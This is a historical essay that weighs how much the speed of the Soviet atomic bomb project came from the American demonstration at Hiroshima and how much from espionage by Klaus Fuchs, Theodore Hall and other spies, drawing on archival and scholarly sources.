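# The Soviet atomic bomb after Hiroshima: how much came from the demonstration and how much from espionage

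## The question, and what building a bomb required

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb, RDS-1, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949, four years after the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Historians credit two causes for the Soviet speed. One is the demonstration effect, in which a follower moves faster because someone else has publicly shown that a thing can be done. After Hiroshima nobody had to wonder whether an atomic bomb would work, and Stalin ordered a crash programme with first claim on the state's money, people and materials. The other cause is espionage. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, and several other spies sent Moscow secrets from the American project.

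The Soviet Union surprised almost everyone by testing an atomic bomb only four years after Hiroshima. The war had killed 26 or 27 million Soviet people and ruined European Russia, as the historian David Holloway recalled in *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018). American guesses about when the Soviets would have a bomb ranged from two years to never, according to the historian Michael Gordin in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, and as late as September 1948 the CIA thought mid-1953 was the probable date. Yet the Soviet project was slower than the American one, which took about three and a half years even though the Americans didn't know in advance that a bomb could be built. Gordin notes that no state has beaten the American time since.

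After the Cold War, the KGB, the Soviet security service, claimed that espionage, not science, had produced the Soviet bomb. *Soviet scientists speak out*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports that Yuli Khariton, the chief designer, and his colleague Yuri Smirnov wholly rejected this claim. A US Air Force Academy study, *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (2001), stresses outstanding pre-war physics and the top priority the project received after the American explosions. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Soviet Atomic Program* (2014) estimates that spying saved six months to two years. The question also matters for AI, where developers now follow rivals who have already shown what a system can do, so a government that wants to slow a follower has to know what the follower lacks.

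### Fission and the two fissile materials

When a neutron strikes the nucleus of a uranium atom, the nucleus can split into two lighter ones. This process, called fission, was discovered by Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin in December 1938. The products weigh slightly less than the original nucleus, and the missing mass appears as energy. Fehner and Gosling (2012) explain in *The Manhattan Project*, a US Energy Department history, that fission also releases several new neutrons. Those neutrons can split more nuclei, which release more neutrons, in a chain reaction. If on average one neutron from each fission causes another fission, the reaction runs steadily and gives off heat, as in a reactor. If more than one does, the number of fissions multiplies with every round, which can cause an explosion.

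Physicists in several countries understood this by 1940. The difficulty was obtaining the material. Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons. More than 99% of it is uranium-238, which cannot sustain the chain reaction of a bomb. Uranium-235 can, but it makes up only 0.7%. The two are chemically identical, so a plant has to separate them by their slight difference in mass, and in 1939 nobody had a proven way to do that in quantity.

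The other fissile material, plutonium-239, has to be made in a reactor, where uranium-238 captures neutrons and then decays in two steps into plutonium. Because plutonium is a different element, a chemical plant can extract it from the used uranium. This avoids isotope separation but requires a working reactor. The early reactors ran on uranium metal set in graphite, which slows neutrons and makes them more likely to cause fission. Both materials had to be very pure, because impurities absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction.

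Plutonium also makes the bomb itself harder to design. A bomb has to bring its fissile material into an explosive state before the first energy released blows everything apart. For uranium-235 a fairly simple method works, and the Americans trusted it enough to use the weapon without a full test. The same method fails with plutonium because impurities in the metal set off the reaction too early, wasting most of the material. Los Alamos therefore turned to implosion, which compresses a plutonium core with explosives. Hardly anyone had studied implosion before, and the Americans were unwilling to use it untested. A stolen design was therefore more useful to a country trying to copy a plutonium bomb than a uranium one, and the first Soviet bomb used plutonium.

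### An industry more than a laboratory

A state that wanted a bomb in 1945 had to find and mine uranium, refine it, build reactors or separation plants (the Americans built both), extract the fissile material and design a weapon around it. Of the roughly $1.9 billion the Americans spent to the end of 1945, about 80% went to the plants that produced fissile material and 4% went to Los Alamos, where Fuchs worked. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) gives these figures, using site costs from the Brookings Institution's *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*.

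Money is an imperfect guide to time, because a cheap task can hold up an expensive one. But Wellerstein's figures fit what happened to the Germans, who had much of the science and never came near an industrial programme. They also explain why the Americans disagreed about what the "secret" of the bomb was. Many physicists thought it was the physics, which Gordin judges not to have been very hard. General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the American project, thought it was construction and logistics. Groves badly overestimated how long the Soviet Union would need, but Gordin finds that the obstacles Groves had in mind, such as scarce uranium and ruined heavy industry, were the ones that slowed the Soviet project most.

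The Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, also provides a timetable for comparison. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about uranium bombs in August 1939, but his letter brought only modest research funds. The chemist Glenn Seaborg identified plutonium in February 1941. The full-scale programme began only in 1942, after the attack on Pearl Harbor, and the National Park Service gives 18 June as its official start. On 2 December 1942 Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction. Three large reactors followed at Hanford in Washington State, with uranium separation plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. At its peak the project employed 130,000 people. It tested a plutonium bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, in what is known as the Trinity test. The Hiroshima bomb of 6 August used uranium-235, and the Nagasaki bomb of 9 August used plutonium.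 According to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the government released the Smyth Report, its official account of the bomb's development, on 12 August.

The American project took a little over 31 months to get from Fermi's reactor to the Trinity test. The Soviet project achieved its first chain reaction on 25 December 1946 and tested its bomb 32 months later. It went no faster than the American project over this stretch, even though it had proof that the bomb worked and a stolen description of it. But the Soviet Union was much poorer and might have taken far longer without them.

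### Five things a follower can gain

A follower can get at least five kinds of help from a pioneer: the belief that a bomb is possible, the political priority to fund it, knowledge of which technical routes work, the technical detail needed to carry them out, and the materials. A public explosion, a published report and a spy each provide much more of some of these than of others.

| Gain | Public explosion | Published report | Spy |
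|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that it is possible | Settles the matter | Adds little after an explosion | Only as far as leaders trust the spy |
| Political priority | Strong, through fear of the rival | Weak | Weak without trust |
| Which routes work | Shows that at least one does | Yes, in outline | Yes, often earlier and more fully |
| Technical detail | Almost none | Little, because censors remove it | Yes |
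| Materials | None | None | Next to none |

The mathematician Norbert Wiener made the boldest claim for the importance of believing a bomb was possible. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he wrote that the largest single item of information anyone could publish about atomic explosives was that they exist. He argued that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is already "some fifty per cent" of the way there. Wiener did not explain how he arrived at this figure, and it is hard to see what could support it. His claim is still plausible for research, because people who know an answer exists do not abandon the search after the first failures. It is much less plausible for mines and reactors, since confidence does not shorten the time needed to build them.

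In the autumn of 1945, Time's *International Heads Up* printed a statement by the Atomic Scientists of Chicago, a group of Manhattan Project veterans. They wrote that the greatest secret had been that a bomb was possible, and that the Smyth Report had then given away the most essential remaining secret by describing how development had to proceed. They expected other countries to need two to five years. The Soviet Union took four, and the scientists had based their forecast only on the demonstration and the report, without mentioning spies. That counts somewhat against the view that espionage was indispensable. It cannot settle how much time espionage saved, because a Soviet bomb a year later would also have fit the forecast.

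The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) later sorted dangerous information in a similar way. A "data hazard" comes from specifics such as a blueprint, an "idea hazard" from a general idea that a capable developer can work out alone, and an "attention hazard" from pointing people towards something already known. Bostrom adds that merely demonstrating a nuclear bomb can make others more likely to build one. Political priority most resembles the attention hazard. Soviet physicists learned little physics from Hiroshima, but Soviet leaders could no longer treat the bomb as a project for a small laboratory.

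Groves paid for several processes at once because nobody knew which would succeed. A country that later learned which ones worked could in principle pick one. In practice the Soviet Union, like the United States, pursued every path, as Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, so it did not get the full saving. The Smyth Report concentrated on physics because that was the least secret part. Wellerstein points out that official accounts left out the chemistry, the metallurgy and the construction of the large plants. Spies could add most in those areas.

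None of the three channels delivered uranium by the ton. Holloway said that in August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where its uranium would come from. A trust under Groves then controlled 97% of the world's known supply, according to Gordin. Soviet teams did find about a hundred tons of uranium oxide in occupied Germany, but they owed that to military victory and a diligent search, not to the demonstration or espionage.

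### How much later, without it?

To ask how much a cause contributed is to ask a counterfactual question, one about what would have happened had the cause been absent. For this history the useful form is: how much later would the Soviet Union have tested its first bomb without X, all else equal? If T is the date of the test, then

time saved by X = T(without X) − T(with X).

The end point has to stay fixed. Gordin shows that American forecasters repeated "five years" for years partly because they never specified whether they meant a working reactor, a first test or a stockpile. The end point here is the first test, so T(with X) is 29 August 1949.

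Saving time on a task brings the bomb forward only if that task is on the project's critical path, the chain of tasks that fixes its finishing date. If the weapon designers would finish while the reactors were still making plutonium, a stolen drawing that let them finish a year sooner would not bring the test any closer. According to Khariton, the project's scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, reckoned that the German uranium saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. Whether it also saved a year on the bomb depends on whether anything else would have held up the later production reactor in the meantime.

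It is harder to remove the demonstration while holding all else equal than to remove the spies. Without the spies, the Americans still build and use the bomb, publish the Smyth Report, and keep the rest to themselves. Removing the demonstration by removing the whole Manhattan Project would also leave the spies with nothing to steal. A fairer comparison keeps the project and the spies inside it but has Washington hide the success, with no bombing and no announcement. Moscow might still have heard of Trinity from its agents, and its response would then have depended on whether it believed them.

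There is reason to doubt that the Soviet government would have acted on espionage alone. Stalin, his foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov and Lavrenti Beria, the police chief who oversaw both intelligence and the bomb project, were well informed about the American work by 1945. Yet they felt no urgency even on the eve of the Trinity test, according to a Carnegie Corporation of New York summary of Holloway's research (1995). One KGB officer said this was because Beria doubted his own intelligence reports. On that evidence, the spies' reports were much less useful before Hiroshima than after it. The explosion also made the stolen design more useful. Khariton told The Independent that the Soviet team had been working on its own design but chose the American one because it had already worked. The demonstration's effect also depended on espionage. Once Stalin had promised Kurchatov anything he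 asked for, Kurchatov used those resources to follow the Manhattan Project's route, about which Fuchs had already supplied much detail, according to The New York Review of Books.

When causes depend on each other in this way, their separate effects do not add up to their combined effect. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the bomb takes four years with both the demonstration and the spies, six with the demonstration alone, ten with the spies alone and eleven with neither. Removing the spies adds two years and removing the demonstration adds six, for a total of eight, but removing both adds only seven. The spies save two years with the demonstration and one year without it, so a statement such as "espionage supplied a quarter of the speed-up" has no fixed meaning unless it specifies which cause is counted first.

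Overlap between sources can cause the opposite error, which is to underestimate each one. The Smyth Report and the spies both described, in outline, which routes to fissile material had worked. Without one, the Soviets would still have had the outline from the other, so each looks nearly worthless if only that source is removed, even if losing both would have led to a year of false starts. A low estimate for espionage may therefore mean that the spies brought little of use, or only that the American government had published part of the same information.

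## 1939 to July 1945: a well-informed programme that stayed small

Before August 1945 the Soviet Union had its spies' reports but no demonstration, so the war years are the nearest thing to a test of what espionage could achieve alone. The test is imperfect because for most of that time the country was fighting Germany for its survival.

### What Soviet physicists could do unaided

Soviet nuclear physics was already strong in the 1930s. Abram Ioffe, director of the Leningrad Physical-Technical Institute, opened a nuclear physics department there in December 1932 and within months put the young Kurchatov in charge. The city's Radium Institute built Europe's first cyclotron, a machine that accelerates charged particles to fire at nuclei. Leading foreign physicists came to Soviet conferences, among them Paul Dirac in 1933 and Rudolf Peierls in 1937. A history from the archive of the Russian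 Academy of Sciences, *Атомная эра* ("The Atomic Era"), places Soviet physicists close behind the leaders in the field. At an Academy session in March 1936, the authorities pressed for physics to be technically useful and ideologically sound, and the physicists had to defend nuclear research as worth doing at all.

In 1940 two of Kurchatov's students, Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak, found that uranium nuclei occasionally split spontaneously, without being struck by a neutron. They detected this with an ionisation chamber, which registers the electric charge that fission fragments leave in a gas. According to *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025), Kurchatov insisted on a control experiment because he worried that cosmic rays might be causing the fissions. The students repeated the work at night in a Moscow metro station, where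 the ground overhead blocked some of the rays. Spontaneous fission later turned out to be why the simpler kind of bomb would not work with plutonium.

In papers of 1939 and 1940, Khariton and the theorist Yakov Zeldovich set out the conditions under which uranium could sustain a chain reaction. Natural uranium might do so with heavy water, which contains a heavier isotope of hydrogen, to slow the neutrons. With ordinary water, the uranium would need to be slightly enriched in uranium-235. In 1941 they calculated the critical mass, the smallest amount of fissile material that will sustain an explosive chain reaction, and concluded that a bomb would need a small quantity rather than tons. The German invasion stopped them from publishing these results.

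Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that the two men relied heavily on a paper Peierls had published in a Cambridge journal. In 1940 Peierls, by then a refugee in Birmingham, and his colleague Otto Frisch built on the same paper in a memorandum that persuaded the British government to look into a bomb. Soviet theorists therefore reached the central result about a year after the British, using an open publication and their own mathematics. Peierls recalled in his memoirs that he had wondered whether to publish the paper.

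The Soviet government showed much less interest than its physicists. Soviet researchers learned of the American and German work from a 1940 article in the New York Times, according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995). That July, three senior academicians urged the government to start separating uranium isotopes and to build up a state reserve of uranium. The Academy of Sciences set up a commission on the subject. But when Nikolai Semenov, a future Nobel laureate, wrote to the ministry for the oil industry to ask for faster work on a bomb, officials practically ignored him. Most people who thought about the matter expected no practical results for at least 15 to 20 years, according to *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*.

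Some Soviet veterans later made larger claims. Petrzhak thought that without the war his colleagues might have achieved a chain reaction before 1942, and Andronik Petrosyants, who later headed the state committee for atomic energy, thought the army could have had nuclear weapons within a couple of years. Vladimir Shamberg, who wrote the Air Force Academy study, attributes Petrosyants's claim to patriotic feeling. The physicists had most of the theory but almost no uranium, and this shortage counts against both claims. Kurchatov later asked for 50 tonnes of uranium metal for an experimental reactor alone, and the Soviet Union mined no uranium ore until 1942, according to Medvedev (2015), in *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag*.

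### The MAUD report reaches Moscow

Germany invaded on 22 June 1941, the day builders in Leningrad finished what was then the largest cyclotron in Europe. Fission research largely stopped. Ioffe's institute moved many of its staff to Kazan, some joined the army, and Kurchatov went to the Black Sea to protect warships against magnetic mines.

In Britain, the memorandum by Frisch and Peierls had led to the MAUD Committee, a group of six physicists. They reported in July 1941 that a uranium bomb was feasible in perhaps two or three years. A Soviet agent obtained their report, and it reached Moscow in October. Holloway identifies the agent as John Cairncross, while Shamberg credits Donald Maclean with an earlier message about British plans. Cairncross and Maclean both belonged to the Cambridge Five spy ring.

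That same October Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, briefed President Roosevelt on the British findings, and Roosevelt told him to explore the idea. The Soviet government did nothing. Holloway explains that a weapon three years away was of little interest while the German army was advancing on Moscow, and that Beria apparently suspected disinformation because the material from the Cambridge spies seemed too good.

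The German advance would have been reason enough not to act in October 1941, but it does less to explain the delay into the following year. Stalin signed the first order for uranium research in September 1942, during the Battle of Stalingrad, when the military position was still desperate. If the country could spare resources for a small research effort then, it could presumably have done so a few months earlier, though the war ruled out anything expensive.

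The evidence for Beria's suspicion is thinner, and the accounts disagree. Carnegie Quarterly quotes a letter in which one KGB officer told another that Beria thought from the beginning that the enemy was trying to lure the Soviet Union into huge, pointless spending. History Today's *Radioactive Leak* gives a similar account and adds that Beria stayed sceptical even after the 1942 decision. Shamberg, however, attributes the disbelief to Stalin, who thought a bomb of such power impossible. Kovalchuk and colleagues, who work at the institute that grew out of Kurchatov's laboratory, write that Beria treated the reports with the utmost care.

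In a letter prepared for Stalin in March 1942, Beria summarised the British work and recommended coordinating Soviet research. He may still have doubted the intelligence and passed it on because withholding true reports from Stalin could have been dangerous. The KGB letter also calls for some caution, because the KGB later claimed credit for the bomb and had an interest in blaming the delay on someone who had ignored its agents. It seems safe to say that distrust at the top delayed the programme by some months, but it is much harder to say whose distrust it was.

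Several sources that agreed with one another seem to have overcome the doubts. A report on German uranium research reached Stalin by a different route. Flerov, by now in the armed forces, noticed that British, American and German journals had stopped publishing on fission, and in mid-1942 he wrote to Stalin that other countries must be working on a weapon. Shamberg doubts that Flerov's letter was decisive. But Leonid Kvasnikov, an intelligence officer responsible for science and technology, had noticed the same silence and told his stations abroad to find out which research centres were involved.

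### Four decisions and very little uranium

Ioffe drafted the order for a feasibility study that Stalin signed on 28 September 1942. UMD Digital Archive reproduces it as *Decree No. 2352 cc of Ukrainian State Committee of Defence* (1942), although the committee was the Soviet one in Moscow. The State Defence Committee, the small group under Stalin that ran the war, told the Academy of Sciences to resume work on fission, organise a special laboratory, and report by 1 April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible. It also called for small-scale equipment for separating isotopes.

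The Wilson Center's *Report of Secretariat of Council of People’s Commissars of USSR* (February 1943), a progress report to Molotov, shows that even that work ran late. The laboratory had been set up in Kazan under Kurchatov, but one of the separation devices existed only as a design, and the scientists had delivered the plans for another in mid-December instead of on 20 October. Nobody had begun the experiments on uranium-235. Two ministries had failed to supply metals, and a third had failed to supply two lathes, because the Academy had never sent in the request forms.

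On 11 February 1943 the State Defence Committee put Kurchatov in charge of the scientific work and moved part of his group to Moscow, where the Academy founded Laboratory No. 2 on 12 April. Molotov oversaw the project for the government. Kurchatov now had until 5 July to report on whether a bomb was possible. Fermi's reactor in Chicago had been running for ten weeks when the committee set him this task.

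Kurchatov and his colleagues were not sure that the project was the right use of their time. Holloway says Kurchatov doubted that the work could help the war effort. Pyotr Kapitsa, the most famous Soviet experimental physicist, told Molotov that the atomic bomb was a matter for the future, not a weapon of this war. Kurchatov started with 20 kilograms of uranium, one gram of radium, two lathes, 30,000 rubles and ten apartments, according to Kovalchuk and colleagues. Medvedev says the uranium was only 700 grams of powder left over from before the war. The first ten people from Kazan did not transfer permanently to Moscow until August, according to Scientific Russia's *nuclear research origins*.

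The shortage of uranium was worse than the shortage of staff. On 27 November 1942 the State Defence Committee ordered the country's first uranium mine, at Taboshar in Tajikistan. By May 1943 the works there were producing concentrate at a rate of four tonnes a year, 40% of it uranium, which would yield at most 1.6 tonnes of metal. At that rate Kurchatov would have waited more than thirty years for the 50 tonnes he wanted for an experimental reactor, and he wanted another 150 for a production reactor. The planners hoped to triple output by the end of 1943, which would have cut the wait for the first 50 tonnes to about ten years.

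In July 1943 the committee tried to speed up mining by sending 18 physicists and chemists to Taboshar, along with 450 students on their summer holidays. Medvedev calls the plan unrealistic. The mines still had to be built, and donkeys and camels had to carry the ore along mountain paths to the enrichment plant.

By the spring of 1944 Kurchatov had reported that the theoretical work was complete and that he could not start practical work without uranium. On 8 April the State Defence Committee approved a plan for 1944 and gave the laboratory 4 million rubles. It also told the ministry for non-ferrous metals to produce 500 kilograms of uranium metal that year, a hundredth of what the experimental reactor needed. At the end of April Laboratory No. 2 had 74 employees: 25 scientists, 6 engineers and technicians, 12 workers and 31 support staff. The Manhattan Project had more than 1,700 times as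 many people at its peak.

The laboratory did make progress. In September 1944 it started up a cyclotron, using parts that two of its staff had brought out of Leningrad. The cyclotron let Kurchatov's brother Boris make traces of plutonium and begin to study its chemistry. But Kurchatov had just spent a month reading about 3,000 pages of new material on the uranium problem, and the comparison with the work abroad dismayed him.

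On 29 September Kurchatov appealed to Beria in a letter published in part as *Letter, Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program*. He described a concentration of scientific and engineering power abroad unprecedented in the history of science, and called the Soviet situation "completely unsatisfactory". In the fuller text that Kovalchuk and colleagues print, he wrote that raw materials and isotope separation were in the worst state, that the laboratory lacked equipment, and that the other organisations involved had no common leadership and did not see why the problem mattered. Molotov was still responsible for the project, so Kurchatov was in effect bypassing him.

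Kurchatov had already asked for unified leadership on 27 November 1942, when he proposed a special committee for the bomb, attached to the State Defence Committee, with Molotov as chair and leading physicists as members. Stalin set up a committee of this kind on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima. The Soviet leadership had known for almost three years how a serious project might be organised and had chosen not to set one up.

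### Was December 1944 the turning point?

Kurchatov's appeal seems to have had some effect. On 3 December 1944 the State Defence Committee adopted "urgent measures" for Laboratory No. 2, gave it land in Moscow for new buildings, and made Beria responsible for the uranium work. Lev Ryabev, the last head of the Soviet ministry for nuclear weapons production, regarded this decision as the project's turning point. If Ryabev is right, Hiroshima sped up a programme that had already passed its turning point, and the demonstration deserves less credit than it usually gets.

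This view has some merit. Beria was a far more effective manager than Molotov, and Holloway agrees that the project moved faster under him. In May 1945 the State Defence Committee ordered more uranium ore and a new institute in Moscow to extract the metal, due to open by the following January. That same month Beria and Kurchatov asked for about 400 more people for the laboratory, which had employed about a hundred in 1944.

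This growth was still on the scale of a laboratory. The 400 included support staff, and Holloway describes the plans of May 1945 as essentially laboratory work. He estimates that the entire Soviet project employed about 1,000 people or fewer in early 1945. It had no large reactor under construction and no assured supply of uranium. Shamberg reports that Khariton and Smirnov called its resources up to 1945 "insignificant". Beria's motives are uncertain. Holloway describes him as always looking for more things to control, so his takeover need not mean that Stalin had given the bomb a higher priority. Management improved in December 1944, but the decision to spend whatever a bomb would cost came after Hiroshima.

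Holloway has seen a similar estimate, about 1,000 people, for the German project. The Germans never obtained the MAUD report, while the Soviet government received it in 1941 and much more intelligence afterwards. Good intelligence evidently had not made the Soviet effort larger than the German one. The comparison is rough, since Germany started earlier and fought a different war, but it suggests that knowing about a rival's work had little influence on how much a government spent.

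A crash programme does not always require a demonstration. Roosevelt's government built up the Manhattan Project without one because it had money to spare, trusted its scientists and feared a German bomb. Stalin had far less money, and his trust in both scientists and spies was limited. Even a leader who believed every report might have held back. Holloway, in *Stalin and Intelligence*, argues that Stalin deliberately kept his distance from the intelligence on the American bomb, and a Stanford summary of the chapter calls this judgement correct. A Soviet bomb project begun in 1942 could not have helped to defeat Germany, since even the Americans, with vastly greater resources, tested their bomb two months after the German surrender.

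The months between Germany's surrender and Hiroshima are the most informative, because fighting Germany no longer limited the project. By then Soviet agents had reported that the Americans planned to test a plutonium bomb in July, but Stalin did not order a crash programme. If the war against Germany had been the only obstacle, the request in May would probably have been for far more than 400 people, or at least a new decision would have followed the reports of the test. But the period lasted only three months, European Russia was in ruins, and Stalin was moving half a million troops east to fight Japan. The wartime record does not rule out that he would have expanded the project in 1946 without any demonstration.

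Without the intelligence, the Soviet leadership would probably not have restarted fission research in the middle of the war. By the summer of 1945 Kurchatov had a working laboratory, a group of physicists who had worked together for two years, and research under way on both uranium-235 and plutonium. When Stalin decided to build a bomb whatever resources it took, he could expand this organisation at once.

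## What Fuchs, Hall and the other spies passed on

By the summer of 1945 Kurchatov probably knew more about the American project than anyone else outside it. Khariton later called him "one of the most informed nuclear physicists in the world", according to *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*. Most of what he knew about the project came from a handful of spies in Britain and the United States. Historians know far more about some of these spies than about others.

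The KGB (a name historians also use for its predecessors) and its rival, the military intelligence service GRU, ran the spies. The KGB's work is fairly well documented. American codebreakers deciphered some of its wartime cables in the Venona project, several spies confessed, and a former KGB officer, Alexander Vassiliev, copied extracts from its files into notebooks that became public in 2009. Much less information has emerged from the GRU. The historian John Earl Haynes says in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *John Earl Haynes’s Interview* (2017) that the Venona cables contain cover names nobody has matched to a person, so there may be spies we know nothing about.

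Russian agencies have released documents too, but they chose which ones. In the early 1990s the KGB gave about 300 pages to a history institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences. The institute's journal was about to print most of them in 1992 when the Ministry of Atomic Power had the issue withdrawn, as Holloway recounts in *Soviet Nuclear History* (Cold War International History Project Bulletin, 1994). The ministry feared that publishing two of the documents would breach the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. One of them described the American plutonium bomb, based on information from Fuchs.

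### Britain first

For the first two or three years the best sources were British. John Cairncross, whom Holloway credits with passing on the MAUD report, was secretary to Lord Hankey, a minister who chaired a committee supervising the British atomic work. Cairncross saw the reports sent to Hankey's office, so he could tell Moscow what senior scientists thought feasible and who was working on it. The delivery of the MAUD report is one of the best documented because the Russian translation that Kurchatov read is now in print.

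Late in 1941 Cairncross also confirmed gossip from a communist doctor in New York, who had told the KGB that Harold Urey, an American Nobel laureate, was about to visit London to discuss an enormously powerful explosive. Moscow then used Cairncross's reports to compile a list of American scientists and ordered its New York officers to recruit them, but the officers never recruited any. Britain remained the main source on the American project because the British and American governments exchanged information.

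According to Haynes, the KGB thought Russia had plenty of good theorists and needed people who worked on the practical side. In America it failed to get such a source in Boris Podolsky, a senior theorist who had written a famous paper with Einstein. In 1943 he brought the Soviet embassy a memorandum on separating isotopes, but he wanted a scientific post in the Soviet Union and wouldn't join the Manhattan Project. The GRU did better with Clarence Hiskey, a chemist on the project, until the FBI saw him with a Soviet officer. The US Army then called him up as a reserve officer and posted him to rural Canada for the rest of the war.

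In early 1944 the KGB finally recruited an active source in the American project, an engineer named Russell McNutt. He worked for Kellex, the firm designing a huge separation plant at Oak Ridge. The KGB wanted him to move to the site, but McNutt had put money into a summer resort in upstate New York and refused to leave.

### Klaus Fuchs

Fuchs, a communist who had fled Nazi Germany, offered himself to Soviet intelligence while working on the British project. The GRU ran him until he crossed the Atlantic with a group of British scientists in late 1943, then handed him to the KGB. In New York he worked on gaseous diffusion, which separates isotopes by forcing a uranium gas through a membrane with tiny holes. He met his courier, the American chemist Harry Gold, in February 1944. Fuchs then moved to Los Alamos without being able to tell his handlers, who lost contact with him for months. Contact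 resumed when he visited his sister in early 1945, so his reports on the weapon itself reached Moscow only in the last months of the war.

No other known spy had access comparable to that of Fuchs. At Los Alamos he belonged to the theoretical division and wrote reports with its head, Hans Bethe. Alan Carr, the senior historian at the laboratory's classified library, writes in *The Story of Oscar Seborer, Atomic Spy* (2020) that Fuchs knew as much as anyone about the implosion bomb because he had played a major part in developing it. Carr adds that Fuchs had earlier helped to design the control system of the diffusion plant.

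Fuchs's reports covered the special difficulty with plutonium, the principle of implosion and the overall design of the bomb, including a sketch. He kept spying for the Soviet Union after returning to Britain in 1946. He also passed on early American work on the hydrogen bomb and told Moscow how few bombs the Americans had. Carnegie Quarterly puts the number at nine in 1946 and thirteen in 1947.

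The accounts disagree on whether the spies told Moscow that the United States planned to use the bomb against Japan. Carnegie Quarterly writes that Fuchs reported a plan to test the bomb on 10 July 1945 and to use it against Japan if the test succeeded. Holloway, whose book Carnegie Quarterly was summarising, later told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, in 2018, that he had seen no document showing that Moscow knew of the plan to use it. He confirmed that agents reported the July date, the use of plutonium and an estimate of the bomb's force that proved far too low.

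The Venona cables led investigators to Fuchs, and he confessed in January 1950. Soviet documents show what information the Soviets received from him, and the three sources largely agree. Haynes cautions that Fuchs played down his later spying in Britain, so the confession is more reliable about his spying in America.

### The other sources at Los Alamos and the plants

Theodore Hall graduated from Harvard at 18 and went straight to Los Alamos, where he worked on the plutonium bomb as a junior physicist. He approached Soviet intelligence himself while on leave in New York in October 1944, though making contact took some effort. Hall described the laboratory and its staff and later gave information on implosion. The Venona cables and Vassiliev's notebooks both identify him. The FBI questioned Hall in 1951, but he was never tried. In old age he came close to a full confession, saying that he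 had wanted to prevent an American monopoly.

David Greenglass was an army machinist who made models of parts for the implosion bomb. His brother-in-law Julius Rosenberg, who ran a network of engineers for the KGB, recruited him in late 1944 through Greenglass's wife, Ruth. Greenglass understood little of the physics and could only describe what the workshops were making. He confessed in 1950 and testified against the Rosenbergs. He later retracted part of his testimony about his sister Ethel, but the Venona cables and KGB files independently confirm that he was a spy.

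The evidence on George Koval is much weaker. He was born in America to communist parents who moved to the Soviet Far East, and he trained as an engineer in Moscow before the GRU sent him back. The US Army drafted him and, by chance, assigned him to the Manhattan Project. He worked on radiation safety at Oak Ridge and then at a plant in Ohio, and left in 1946. His job would have taught him how the plants handled radioactive material. But little public evidence shows what he sent or when it arrived, and Haynes is unsure how much of the story is reliable.

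Oscar Seborer's name came to light only in 2019, when Klehr and Haynes (2019), in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, reported finding him in the FBI's files. He was another army technician, at Oak Ridge and from December 1944 at Los Alamos, where he worked on electrical equipment and helped to prepare the Trinity test. In 1955, an informant in the American Communist Party reported that a lawyer named Isidore Needleman had written beside Seborer's name that he had "handed over to them the formula for the 'A' bomb", and had then burned the paper. Vassiliev's notebooks mention a Los Alamos source called "Godsend" who closely matches Seborer and, like him, had two brothers in the same network.

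Carr thinks Seborer saw only a limited part of the project, and found nothing in the laboratory's records to support the New York Times's suggestion that Seborer probably knew more than the other three spies at Los Alamos. According to a 1947 KGB message, Seborer's group "had hardly been used for work". Klehr and Haynes suggest that he may have supplied the GRU before the KGB took over, but they admit they know only that he provided something. A lawyer's remark about a "formula" is poor evidence of what Seborer provided, because there is no single formula for an atomic bomb.

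Several memoirs by former KGB officers caused more confusion in the early 1990s by describing a Los Alamos spy called "Perseus". Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, still thought Perseus might be a hoax, a mistranslation or a real person. Klehr and Haynes conclude that Russian intelligence made him up to protect Hall, who was still alive.

### What was new to Kurchatov

Kurchatov first read the intelligence in the autumn of 1942. He judged that the MAUD report was the work of very good physicists and concluded that a bomb was much more feasible than he and his colleagues had believed. Soviet theorists were already familiar with the idea of a small critical mass, but British research now supported it, and the report added a method for obtaining the uranium-235.

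The early intelligence changed Soviet plans most in the choice of a method for separating isotopes. TASS's *Russian intelligence declassifies batch of documents related to Soviet atomic project* (2025) quotes a 14-page memorandum that Kurchatov wrote in March 1943 and Russian intelligence handed over in 2025. Kurchatov considered the material on isotope separation the most valuable part. He was surprised that the British favoured diffusion through a membrane, because Soviet physicists thought it practically useless for heavy elements and preferred the centrifuge, which spins a gas so that the heavier atoms collect towards the outside.

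Kurchatov wrote that the early Soviet work had used only the centrifuge. This was a slight exaggeration, since Wilson Center Digital Archive's *About Implementation of the Decree No. 2352 cc* (1943) shows that an institute was also planning a device that separates isotopes by heat. But the work did change direction. On 30 July 1943, Kovalchuk and colleagues report, Kurchatov asked the government to have a diffusion machine designed, along with a plant to make the uranium gas it would need. Kurchatov put the physicist Isaak Kikoin in charge of separation. According to *Employees of the Institute of Metal Physics of the Ural Branch*, Kikoin directed work on both diffusion and the centrifuge that year.

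Knowing that others had chosen diffusion to enrich uranium did not make a diffusion plant quick to build. Holloway said that the Soviet Union obtained no highly enriched uranium until 1951. If it had come earlier, the first Soviet bomb would have been a uranium bomb. The stolen advice on diffusion was correct and well ahead of its time, but it contributed nothing to the first Soviet test in August 1949.

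By mid-1943 Kurchatov was stressing the value of 237 foreign documents on making plutonium and enriched uranium. His plan for the laboratory included three kinds of reactor and the chemistry of elements heavier than uranium. He knew by then that plutonium should work in a bomb, but he could not know how it behaved because the laboratory had none to measure until its cyclotron produced traces in late 1944.

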